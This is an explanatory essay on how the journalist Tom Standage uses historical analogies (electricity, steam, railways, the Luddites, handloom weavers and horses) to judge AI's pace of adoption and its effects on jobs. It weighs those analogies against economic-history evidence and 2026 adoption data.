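# Tom Standage's historical analogies for AI: electricity, printing, steam and the Luddites

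## How Tom Standage uses history to judge AI

Tom Standage (born 1969) is a British journalist, the deputy editor of The Economist and the author of several popular histories of technology. For at least ten years he has judged artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with older inventions, including steam power, electricity, the railways, the telegraph and an 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. He draws mostly reassuring lessons, though he does not think the changes are painless.

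Standage studied engineering and computing at Oxford and wrote about science and technology for the Guardian and the Daily Telegraph. He joined The Economist as a science correspondent in 1998 and later became its technology editor, business editor and digital editor. He also edits The World Ahead, its annual issue on what to expect in the coming year. Most of his recent signed remarks on AI come from the short letter that opens that issue.

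Standage's career in journalism matters a little for how to read him. In an interview for the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 319*, he contrasted journalism with academic history and described the journalist's skill as "generally being able to pick things up quickly". His analogies tend to be quick too, and some are only a sentence long, so the reader has to supply the premises.

### The books behind the analogies

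*The Victorian Internet* (1998) is a history of the electric telegraph, written with the internet of the 1990s in mind. Telegraph operators had their own slang, couples fell in love over the wires, and criminals used the network for fraud. *The Mechanical Turk* (2002) is about a fake chess-playing automaton that amazed Europe from 1770 onwards.

In *Writing on the Wall* (2013), Standage treats social media as a return to the old habit of passing news from person to person in letters, printed pamphlets and coffee houses. Resilience, a website on society and the environment, quotes him calling the coffee house "an alluring social platform for sharing information". In *A Brief History of Motion* (2021), which runs from the wheel to the self-driving car, he treats the switch from horses to cars as a precedent for today's arguments about driverless cars.

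Each book takes something readers think of as new and describes an older version of it. Standage and the Slate journalist Seth Stevenson later turned this approach into a podcast, *The Secret History of the Future*, promising stories from the history of technology that would "illuminate the present and predict the future". An analogy can illuminate the present by drawing attention to some fact about today's technology, which anyone can then check, but using one to predict the future means relying on it in place of evidence that nobody has yet.

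### What he has said about AI since 2016

His longest treatment is *Artificial intelligence. The return of the machinery question*, a special report in the issue of 25 June 2016. In it, Standage (2016) asked whether AI would "cause mass unemployment or even destroy mankind" and offered history as a source of "helpful clues". The machinery question was the British debate of the early 19th century over whether machines harm workers.

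Deep learning, a technique by which a system learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, prompted Standage's historical comparisons. Search engines, spam filters, translation services and fraud detection systems already used it. Standage reported that investors spent a record $8.5bn on AI companies in 2015, almost four times the sum for 2010. He also cited a forecast from the bank Merrill Lynch that automation might cut employment costs by $9trn by 2025.

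The report then covers the technology, jobs, education and policy, and the ethics and dangers of AI, before its conclusion returns to the question in the title. Its overall answer is reassuring, with qualifications. Mechanisation eventually created far more work than it destroyed, and Standage expected AI to do the same. But the first transition was hard on the people who lived through it, and he wanted governments to do better this time. In a summary of the report a few weeks later, the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2016) similarly wrote that many experts dismiss the idea of a superintelligent machine that threatens humanity and are more worried about economic disruption.

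In 2018 Standage turned to the Mechanical Turk, the subject of the podcast's first episode, Slate's *The Box That A.I. Lives In*. The guests included Luis von Ahn, the founder of CAPTCHA, the puzzle web users solve to prove they are human. Standage told the same story in *The human inside the machine*, a signed column for The Economist's sister magazine 1843. A Hungarian inventor built the Turk to amuse the empress Maria Theresa, and its tours led people to wonder whether a machine could really think.

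The column concludes that modern AI systems also "rely on help from unseen humans", a line a blogger quoted in January 2019 under the heading *The people inside the machine*. Companies improve their systems using the data people leave behind when they search, click and post, so everyone online is in some sense hidden in the Turk's cabinet. This is one of the illuminating analogies. It rests on a single case, but that is enough because one can check whether AI systems depend on human data by looking at the systems themselves, and the argument would hold without the Turk.

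Standage returned to the subject of jobs in March 2019, on a podcast of the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington. According to CGD's *Tom Standage on Sounds Robotic* (2019), the conversation covered the potential upsides of AI and automation, and the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. The unSILOed interview, which followed the publication of *A Brief History of Motion*, used the comparison with horses and cars, and its theme was that present worries about technology echo earlier panics. unSILOed Podcast summarises his advice as taking both prophets and doomsayers with a grain of salt.

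Standage's World Ahead letters contain less history than one might expect. In *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2024*, he expected debate over whether talk of "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) was "a decoy that benefits incumbents". He named faster coding as AI's biggest effect so far. A year later, in *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2025*, Standage (2024) called the spending of more than $1trn on data centres while adoption rates were low the biggest gamble in business history, though he said many workers might be using AI in secret.

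In November 2025, Standage made the comparison explicit in *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2026* (Standage, 2025). He asked whether the AI investment bubble would burst, and answered that a crash would not show the technology to be worthless, just as earlier crashes had not shown railways, electricity or the internet to be worthless. He added that a crash could still do wide economic damage, and that concern about jobs, particularly graduates' jobs, would deepen whatever the markets did.

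The letter for 2027 came out in November 2026, and a Russian site published a translation of it as The Economist's *Мир вступает в опасную эпоху* (2026) ("The world is entering a dangerous era"). Standage attributes the growing resistance to AI more to fear of what may come than to existing harms. He compares AI to a named older technology in only one of the four letters, the one for 2026, and relies on present evidence in the other three.

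The World Affairs Council listed a possible AI bubble among the topics of Standage's online talk on 8 December 2025. AI was also first on the list when he discussed the coming year on public radio in January 2026, in The World's *Brace for a head spinning 2026*. Neither announcement includes a historical parallel.

### Telling Standage's views from the paper's

The Economist prints most of its articles without a byline, so it is easy to credit Standage with opinions he may not hold. It is safer to attribute to him only what he signed or said himself, and to call the rest the paper's view. Special reports do have bylines, and his appears under the title of the 2016 report. His name is also on the World Ahead letters.

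Standage's views are easiest to confuse with The Economist's in the June 2016 issue. It ran an editorial, *March of the machines* (2016), alongside the special report, on the same subject and with the same historical frame. *March of the machines* opens with experts who fear that machinery will "render the population redundant", then reveals that the words are two centuries old. Standage may well have contributed to the editorial, but it is unsigned, so it counts as evidence of The Economist's views.

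The same goes for The Economist's *New normal*, a more recent article that was also released as audio. It discusses an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI might not differ so much from earlier technological revolutions. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning a powerful tool that spreads gradually and stays under human control. Their view is close to Standage's, so the article could easily be quoted as his.

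An Austrian site published a German translation of the 2027 trends, *Diese 10 Trends werden unsere Welt im Jahr 2027 kennzeichnen* (2026), under The Economist's byline, but quoted the opening as Standage's. Since he signed the earlier letters in full, it seems reasonable to treat all of this one as his too.

### The form of the argument

When Standage uses the past to predict, the reasoning has roughly this shape:

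1. Certain past technologies shared a feature.
2. Those technologies had a certain outcome.
3. AI has the feature.
4. **So:** expect that outcome from AI.

The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. How strongly the premises support it depends on the number of cases, whether the shared feature is relevant to the outcome, and the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one.

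The telegraph and the internet make a good test because we now know how the internet turned out. Both carry messages between distant strangers almost instantly. On the telegraph, this led to fraud, secret codes and network security specialists. A reader of *The Victorian Internet* in 1998 could have correctly inferred that the internet would bring plenty of fraud. The inference was good even from a single precedent, because the shared feature explains the outcome: people are easy to cheat when they act on messages from someone they cannot see.

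A second forecast, invented here and not Standage's, is that the internet would help newspapers because the telegraph had. The telegraph brought newspapers fresh news from far away, and the news agencies grew up around it. The internet is faster still, but it took away many of newspapers' readers and much of their advertising. The forecast fails because speed didn't decide the outcome. The telegraph delivered news to editors, who then sold it to the public, while the internet delivers it straight to the public. Both forecasts use the same pair of technologies and the same shared feature, so readers need an account of causes, not just the four-line form, to distinguish the good one from the bad one.

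Standage's central claim in the book is that the telegraph was a greater break than the internet, because it made real-time communication across the globe possible for the first time, whereas the internet gave people more of something they already had. This seems right, but it also gives his critics an argument. If a technology can be a change in kind, then someone has to argue that AI isn't one before the precedents are much use for judging it.

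A handful of past cases is weak evidence about the next one, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how weak. If all *n* past cases had the same outcome, the new case comes at random from the same class, and one starts with no leaning either way, then the chance that the new case goes the same way is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That chance is 2/3 after one precedent, 4/5 after three, and 11/12 after ten. So if three great technologies all spread slowly, there would still be, on that fact alone, a one-in-five chance that the fourth will not.

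The evidence from these analogies could be weaker than that, because the cases are not independent (computers run on electricity). It could also be much stronger, if the mechanism behind a case is known and applies to AI. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that this was partly because owners had to redesign the whole factory around them. If firms have to reorganise in a comparable way before AI is much use to them, that similarity is better evidence than several more historical examples would be.

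Most of the disagreement is about which past technologies AI should be compared with. Economists who compare it with steam and electricity usually class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, groups AI with steam, electricity and computing for these reasons, and concludes that its full economic impact will take time.

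The class is sensible but small, and people chose its members with hindsight. AI could also belong to other classes, some of which appear in Standage's own books. Printing and the telegraph are the precedents if AI is grouped with media. If it is grouped with machines that replaced a living source of work, the precedent is the car, which replaced horses without creating new and better work for them. Choosing that class does not settle whether human workers are more like the horses or the horses' owners.

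Almost none of this applies to Standage's remark about a crash in the 2026 letter. He argued only that investors losing their money does not mean the technology was useless. One counterexample is enough to show that, and he gave three. This is probably the most secure of his analogies, but also among the least ambitious, since it is compatible with AI turning out to be a disappointment.

### Three conclusions that can come apart

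Standage draws three main forecasts from history. The first is that adoption will be slow, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, lags well behind invention. The second is that jobs will adjust as existing work changes and new kinds of work appear, even if particular workers suffer. The third is that people will predict doom and utopia, as they do with each new technology, so neither prediction deserves much trust on its own.

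These reassuring conclusions need different evidence, and any one of them could be wrong while the others hold. The first is about timing, so figures on use can test it. Testing the second requires data on wages and employment over decades. Slow adoption would not guarantee the second conclusion, since a technology can arrive gradually and still leave people worse off. But slow adoption does give workers time to retrain and schools time to change what they teach, so if the first conclusion proved wrong for AI, the second would lose some of its support.

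The third differs because its evidence is a record of what people said. Earlier panics about machines show that panic is a poor guide, but they don't show that the thing feared is harmless. In a comment published by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, a reader makes this objection to historical comparisons in general, without singling out Standage. The commenter thinks Plato was wrong to fear writing but that the critics of algorithmic social media were "essentially correct". To conclude that something won't happen because people have predicted it before, one has to know how often the earlier fears came true, and a collection of the ones that look silly today can't show that.

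## Why electricity and steam suggest slow adoption

The case for expecting AI to spread slowly rests mostly on what economic historians have found about electricity and steam. The best-known example is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, but factory productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s.

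### How factories electrified

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

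Early buyers of large motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts their engines had turned. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement, near the engines they replaced, drove 1,700 looms. Owners could save some fuel this way, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving hardly mattered.

In the 1890s some firms tried group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one set of machines. A few used unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without the shafts, an owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up a lighter building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who used electric drive. Many estimated that they had raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Their estimates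 may be generous, but *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) also found that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those who did not.

The economist Paul David made the delay famous around 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer, which also seemed to be doing little for productivity at the time. Devine's figures show that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity driving American factory machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Over the next ten years, that rate rose to more than 5% a year, and productivity growth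 increased in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Limited supply caused part of the delay, since power from central stations became cheap and widely available only after about 1914. David and Wright think supply doesn't fully explain it, because owners had steam and water plants that still worked, and it did not pay to scrap them.

Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and this change in the labour market. The 40-year lag that people quote for electricity therefore partly reflects conditions in American labour and capital markets, whose timing had no particular connection to the spread of the electric motor.

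### Steam took longer still

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and even then steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated steam's contribution to growth in output per worker by adding the effect of more engines and railways to the effect of the falling cost of steam power and rail transport. The contribution was very small before 1830 and peaked between 1850 and 1875. Crafts put the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity after the first commercial power stations. In the 2004 journal version, he put the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention, which also fits those dates.

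Steam was adopted slowly for a different reason from electricity. For decades the engines weren't good enough. Watt's needed 12.5lb of coal to do what a high-pressure engine of the mid-19th century could do with 5lb, and water remained cheaper for many uses. Electric motors, by contrast, were good enough long before most factories used them effectively. AI has improved much faster than the steam engine did, so the part of steam's delay caused by poor engines is a bad guide to how quickly AI will be adopted. The need for reorganisation might still slow it down.

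The lags also seem to be getting shorter. Crafts thought that computers had raised productivity quickly by historical standards. Kishtainy infers that AI will have its effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, even if that effect falls short of what enthusiasts project.

### Getting from factories to a forecast

Applied to AI, the argument goes something like this:

1. AI raises output substantially only if organisations make complementary changes, such as new procedures, new skills and different products.
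2. Organisations take years to make those changes.
3. **So:** AI's economic effects will lag years behind its capabilities.

The conclusion follows, but "years" could mean three or forty. The argument also assumes that the new technology can't do the reorganising itself. That was obviously true of electricity, since a motor could not redraw a factory's floor plan. Whether AI can reorganise the workplaces that adopt it is probably the main point in dispute.

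It is hard to get a date from the argument because the answer depends on when AI is taken to have started. Electricity took 37 years to go from the first power stations in 1882 to providing about half of factory drive in 1919. Counting from 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, AI would reach the equivalent point in 2049. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it would get there in 2059. The 2012 start puts AI now where electricity was in 1896, when several large plants already used group drive. The 2022 start puts it where electricity was in 1886, when American cities had about 250 of the first reliable motors above one horsepower.

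One could also count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, but adding electricity's 37 years then gives a forecast of 1993, which was plainly wrong. Counting from 2022 gives 2059 with electricity's 37 years and 2102 with steam's 80. History therefore gives some reason to expect a lag, but is very little help in predicting how long it will be.

### Railways, electricity, the internet and a crash

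A long lag is awkward for anyone who has borrowed to build the infrastructure. In his World Ahead letter for 2026, Standage suggested that "rampant spending" on AI infrastructure might be concealing weakness in the American economy. He cited railways, electricity and the internet as technologies that kept their value after a bubble burst.

British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s after a speculative mania, but the trains kept running and traffic grew. Crafts cites figures showing that trains covered about 60m miles a year in the early 1850s, 200m by the mid-1870s and more than 400m by 1910. People also kept using electricity after Samuel Insull's American utility empire failed in 1932, and the internet after technology shares crashed in 2000.

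The value of a technology is therefore different from the value of shares in it. A share price depends on how much profit particular companies will make, and when. It can collapse because competition shifts the gains to customers, or because the gains arrive after the loans fall due. Slow adoption makes such a delay more likely, so a crash would fit the electricity story fairly well.

Standage did not predict a crash, though, or say when AI would pay off, or claim that AI is worth as much as the railways were. The comparison also leaves open how much a crash would leave behind that people could still use. Victorian investors who lost their money had paid for track that trains could use for decades. AI companies spend much of their money on chips that may be out of date within a few years, although the buildings and power connections should last longer.

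### Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not writing about Standage, make the fullest argument that AI in particular will spread slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their argument that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, and that a long series of steps separates the invention of a new capability from its use.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from invention to adoption into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals try the product and find out what it is good for, and then organisations adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. His historical example of the last stage is the electrification of factories. He told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adaptation takes longest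 because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Many doctors say they use AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one step, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

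The argument does not depend on AI's abilities levelling off, so an impressive new model is no evidence against it. This makes it harder to refute, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of the thesis "a very weak claim". They were more definite about the near future: when asked about 2027, they said the world would look much like it did in 2025.

The Economist discussed the thesis in early September 2025, in an unsigned article listed in the guide as *What if artificial intelligence is just a "normal" technology?* The Economist doubted that the two had judged the speed of adoption correctly. This doubt is substantial because someone can accept every stage in their chain and still think that people are moving through them quickly.

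The blogger oliviahelens makes a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She allows that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Her logic seems right, since one would expect a slow start whether or not AI is continuous with them. Even electricity's share of factory drive rose from under 5% to 25% in a single decade.

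### What the 2026 figures show

Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI use is common in American workplaces but mostly light. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

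Electricity took 27 years to reach a quarter of factory drive, and AI has reached a quarter of firms in four, but the two figures measure different things. The Census counts a firm as a user if it does anything at all with AI, whereas Devine measured how much of the machinery's power came from motors. Hours of work are a closer match to Devine's measure. Narayanan's slides, from 2025, give the share of American adults using generative AI as 40% but the share of work hours involving it as only 0.5% to 3.5%. By that measure AI looked more like electricity in the 1890s. The share of hours has surely risen since, but AI's adoption can still look several times faster than electricity's or about as fast, depending on whether one counts firms or hours of work.

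AI should spread fastest in software, but even there releases have lagged behind coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. With all three generations of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, developers recorded 180% more "commits" (bundles of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

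Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to release and get it out. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that comes after it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model gives an idea of how tight this constraint is. If output depends equally on code *C* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1, then

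*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. These figures give code and human effort equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, and the full model has several stages. But more code can raise output only up to a limit whenever the two inputs are such poor substitutes.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

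### Reasons to expect AI to move faster

The clearest difference between AI and electricity is that AI reaches its users over networks, phones and computers they already have. More than a billion people now use it. AI does need new data centres, but a small firm in a remote town can start using a new model on the day it comes out. According to *Gains from factory electrification*, delays in adopting electricity suggest that advances in power transmission and financial markets were important. A forecast for AI should therefore mostly leave out whatever part of electricity's 37 years was spent waiting for cheap power.

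AI can also do some of the work of installing itself. Old software is one thing that holds organisations back, much as old steam plants did, and replacing it used to take years. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising the AI model Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. If AI can make it that much cheaper to scrap old systems, the reason David and Wright give for factory owners' reluctance applies much less to AI.

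AI may speed up invention as well. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare it with the light bulb, which raised productivity once; the dynamo, which prompted further inventions; and the microscope, which made research more efficient. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They still expect the gains to take time, because revolutionary technologies have historically been slow to become part of the economy.

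The usual reply is that the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the software. A rewrite like Bun's is in some ways an easy case, since the old program shows what the new one should do and its users can carry on as before. It is like putting a motor on the old shaft, only much quicker. Changing what an organisation does requires agreement from people who may lose by it, and sometimes from a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical work, such as cutting hair, which a better model can't do by itself.

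How long this reply holds depends partly on how AI develops. Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck in software could ease if AI writes code that needs less review, or takes over more of the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect even AI that improves itself to overcome the external limits, but they acknowledge their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

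## What the Luddites and the machinery question suggest about jobs

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines to defend their wages and trades. The attacks began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, then spread to wool finishers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire. They often signed their threats "Ned Ludd", after a leader who probably never existed. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime.

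The Luddites' aims varied by trade. The Nottinghamshire knitters made their living on the stocking frame, which was already more than two hundred years old. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings. But the Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, did want to get rid of a machine, the shearing frame, because it did their job.

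The journalist Brian Merchant argues in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) that the Luddites opposed the terms on which owners used machines, not technology itself. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. On this reading, the lesson for AI is about who decides how employers use it and who gets the gains. Merchant's case fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where shearing frames would probably have ended the croppers' trade on any terms.

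### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, took up the machinery question in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Ricardo's summary of the workers' view, that machinery is "frequently detrimental to their interests". Ricardo had previously thought that machines benefited everyone, but he now said that the workers were right in principle.

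In David Ricardo's example, a capitalist pays £13,000 a year in wages to workers who produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, and he lives on the £2,000 difference. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for the next year's wages. The capitalist is no poorer, because he owns the machine, but workers who together earned £7,500 a year have lost their jobs.

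Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought inventions came into use gradually, and that owners mostly paid for them from new savings rather than from money that would have gone to wages. His reassurance therefore depended partly on the pace of adoption, as Standage's does.

### Why the work has not run out

Standage's answer to the machinery question starts from the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. His 2016 report cited his best-known pessimistic figure, an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Reading that as a forecast of 47% unemployment would be an example of the fallacy. In 2019, he and Charles Kenny, host of the Center for Global Development's *Sounds Robotic*, discussed the fallacy as it applies to robots.

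The amount of work can grow in several ways. A machine makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it, and the trade may need as many workers as before. If people don't want more of the product, they have money left over to spend on other things, which someone has to make. Machines also leave some tasks to people, and workers who specialise in those tasks become more productive. The economist David Autor, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes alongside the 2016 report, argued that tasks that automation can't replace "are generally complemented by it". Finally, new occupations appear that nobody had thought of. Frey stressed in a World Economic Forum interview at Davos in 2026 that most material progress comes from doing new things.

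The long-run record supports Standage. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the other 39% did not end up idle. Kellogg School of Management (2026) makes the same point with the combine harvester, which lets one farmer bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, and says the displaced labour went into other sectors, "not without some pain". Output per hour in several Western European countries rose 18-fold between 1870 and 1998, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that automation brought no permanent rise in unemployment.

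Daniel Susskind (2025), an economist who is much less sure about the future, describes this history in terms of two opposing forces. Machines substitute for workers in some tasks and complement them in others. Substitution is easy to see and gets most of the press coverage, but the complementing effect has tended to be stronger.

### The weaving example

Employment in a trade equals output times the labour needed for each unit of output:

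*L* = *Y* × *a*

If a machine halves *a*, output *Y* has to double just to keep employment *L* where it was.

The 2016 report took its main example from the economist James Bessen. During the 19th century, the amount of coarse cloth an American weaver could make in an hour rose by a factor of 50, which means the labour per yard fell by 98%. Yet the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. With that fall in labour per yard, output would have had to rise fiftyfold to keep employment level and 200-fold to quadruple it.

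Cloth output probably grew less after 1830 than the fiftyfold gain in output per weaver and the fourfold rise in weavers suggest, because the two figures cover different periods. The fiftyfold gain is measured from the handlooms of about 1800, and New England mills were already running power looms by 1830. The American population also grew about sixfold between 1830 and 1900, so the number of weavers per head fell by about a third. The example does show that a trade can grow while machines take over nearly all of its labour, but some of the growth came from the increase in population.

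How many weavers keep their jobs depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that the price of cloth falls in proportion to the labour in it, and that demand has a constant price elasticity *ε*, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about *ε*%. Employment then changes by a factor of

*a*^(1 − *ε*).

If the labor needed per unit of cloth falls to 2% of its earlier level (*a* = 0.02) and the price elasticity of demand (*ε*) is 1, employment doesn't change. If *ε* is 0.5, people buy seven times as much cloth, but 86% of the weavers lose their jobs. The number of weavers quadruples if *ε* is about 1.35.

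Even this is optimistic for the weavers, because the price of cloth also has to cover cotton, buildings and machines. If weaving labour were half of the cost and nothing else got cheaper, removing 98% of it would cut the price by only 49%. Keeping every weaver in work would then require an elasticity of almost 6. In practice, other costs also fell and incomes rose.

Demand does not always respond this strongly to lower prices. People can eat only so much, so cheaper corn sent workers off the farm. The response can also weaken over time within a single industry. Bessen has argued that cheaper cloth raised demand enormously while most people owned few clothes, but much less once they had plenty, so American textile employment grew for a century and then shrank.

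The 2016 conclusion that automation redefines jobs rather than destroying them was true for a while of bank tellers, another of Bessen's cases. The United States had about 400,000 cash machines by 2010, but the number of tellers had risen from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000, because the machines made branches cheaper to open and tellers moved into sales and customer service. That was a 10% increase, while total American employment grew by about 40%. The number of tellers has since fallen below 400,000 as customers have switched to banking on their phones.

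Bessen's broader evidence is better. Between 1982 and 2012, employment grew faster in American occupations that used computers more. But he also found that, within the same industry, jobs that used computers more replaced those that used them less.

Job counts don't measure pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. If a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people can do it and it tends to pay better. If the machine takes over the hard parts, more people can do the job and the pay tends to fall. An occupation could therefore grow, as weaving did, while the skills of its trained workers lose most of their value.

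### Engels' pause

This is roughly what happened to Britain's handloom weavers. By the usual estimates, about 240,000 of them worked in cotton in the 1820s and about 43,000 by 1850. The power-loom factories were hiring, but mostly women and teenagers.

Workers in general also waited a long time for higher pay. The economist Robert Allen used the name "Engels' pause" for the decades of early British industrialisation when output per worker grew but real wages barely did. In the estimates he used, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, and real wages by 12%. Frey's book *The Technology Trap* (2019) centres on this episode. He argues that generations of workers lost their livelihoods during the adjustment. According to the Center for Global Development's *Carl Benedikt Frey on Sounds Robotic* (2019), he fears that AI and automation could cause the same wage stagnation and inequality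 again.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours faster innovation, replied to this kind of argument in December 2025, though not to Frey by name. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* puts much of the blame on the huge debts Britain was paying off from the Napoleonic Wars and on bad weather that ruined several harvests. It also points to slow growth in labour productivity, less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, which left little new output for anyone to capture.

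Productivity growth of 0.4% a year compounds to about 27% over sixty years, well short of the 46% in Allen's comparison, although that figure covers slightly different dates. Overestimates of output may therefore explain some of the gap between output and wages. But a real wage gain of 12% would still lag behind productivity growth of 27%.

Other parts of ITIF's reply are weaker. It relies partly on a 1983 study by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson that found large material gains after 1820, but Charles Feinstein's 1998 wage series showed much smaller gains. ITIF also cites a finding that labour's share of income hardly changed between 1820 and 1870, but that period includes three decades after 1840, when wages were catching up. And it treats the term "Engels' pause" as suspect because it came from Engels, but Allen coined it in 2009.

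For the analogy with AI, the cause of the pause in wage growth matters more than its exact size. If war debt and poor harvests held wages down, there is less reason to expect AI to do the same. There is more reason to expect it if owners kept the gains because machines had weakened workers' bargaining position.

Standage took all of this into account. Wladawsky-Berger, whose summary draws on both the 2016 report and the accompanying editorial, quotes the judgement that governments "took a century to respond" with new education and welfare systems. The issue recommended lifelong learning, on-the-job training, and online courses and simulations modelled on video games. It also praised Denmark's "flexicurity", under which firms can hire and fire easily while the state supports people who are retraining or looking for work. Pensions and health care would be tied to the worker rather than the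 employer.

Retraining helps only if there are better jobs to train for. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* explains that digitisation removed many middle-wage jobs, such as clerk and bookkeeper, but created high-paid ones for engineers and analysts. That gave governments a reason to help people move into the higher-paid jobs. Nobody knows yet whether AI will leave similar openings in high-paid work.

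### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour might eventually become obsolete, as horses had. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015), by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, gives the figures. The American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced the stagecoach. An observer in 1900 could have accused anyone worried about horses of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". After the car and the tractor arrived, the population fell to three million by 1960.

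Demand for transport grew enormously, but engines took over all the tasks that horses had done. In the formula, *Y* rose while *a* fell almost to zero. If a machine leaves weavers with 2% of the labour, output must rise 50-fold to keep the total amount of work the same. If it leaves 0.1%, output must rise 1,000-fold, and if it leaves none, no increase in output is enough.

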